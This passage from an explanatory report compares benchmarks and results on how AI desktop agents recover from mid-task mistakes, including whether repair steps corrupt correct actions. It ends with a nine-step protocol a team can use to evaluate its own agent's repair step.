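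In the main comparison, each agent resumed from its own failures. GPT 5.5 supplied only 69 of the 2,250 states, probably because it had already solved most of the easier tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of weaker agents. In a fairer comparison, the model trained on recovery examples and Kimi-K3 started from the same states, right after the mistake. The trained model completed 16.6% of tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3.

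Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, pushed desktop agents off course partway through tasks the agents had previously completed. They counted an agent as recovered if it got close enough to its earlier state that replaying the rest of its original actions completed the task. Agents recovered about 18 percentage points more often when the system told them to go back than when it let them carry on. However, an agent that fixed the mistake another way and moved on could count as a failure, so the score may underestimate how well agents repair mistakes without being told to go back.

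The effect on whole tasks was smaller. Bang and colleagues tried four versions of the recovery step with Qwen3.5-9B, and the agent's success rate rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points over three runs. By a rough calculation, the largest gain has a p-value of about 0.03 on its own and about 0.1 after correcting for the four versions tested. In a second comparison, with two runs per agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.5 points and Qwen3.5-9B gained 2.8, while UI-TARS-1.5 lost 1.5 and EvoCUA-32B lost 3.3.

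SecondChance, CUA-Recovery and the main test in *Lost in Recovery* all start from a mistake, so they can measure how often agents correct errors but not how often a repair step spoils correct actions (corruption). UndoBench covers one kind of corruption. In its main test, the first call had worked and repeating it caused the damage. If a team wants to measure its own corruption rate, its test has to include flagged actions that were correct.

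### A protocol for a team's own agent

1. Collect at least 500 recent tasks, and more if a gain of one or two points would matter. Include tasks the agent usually gets right. Use a separate set to tune prompts and thresholds.
2. Before the main test, write down the task groups, the cost of each kind of error and the number of runs. A pilot on 50 tasks can reveal a large loss cheaply.
3. Run the agent in a copy of its real environment, and save its context and the environment at the first flag.
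4. From each saved copy, continue in three ways: execute the flagged action, repair it, or spend the same money on fresh draws. Repeat each at least three times.
5. Score the results with hidden tests and check the final state for side effects. If people do the scoring, don't tell them which version they are looking at.
6. Count corrections and corruptions for each group. Use McNemar's test if there is one run per version, or resample whole tasks if there are several.
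7. Weight the errors by their harm, and report cost and delay for all runs.
8. Keep the repair step only if it does better than both executing the action and drawing again, after counting its costs.
9. Repeat the test whenever the agent, the checker, the repair step or the mix of tasks changes.
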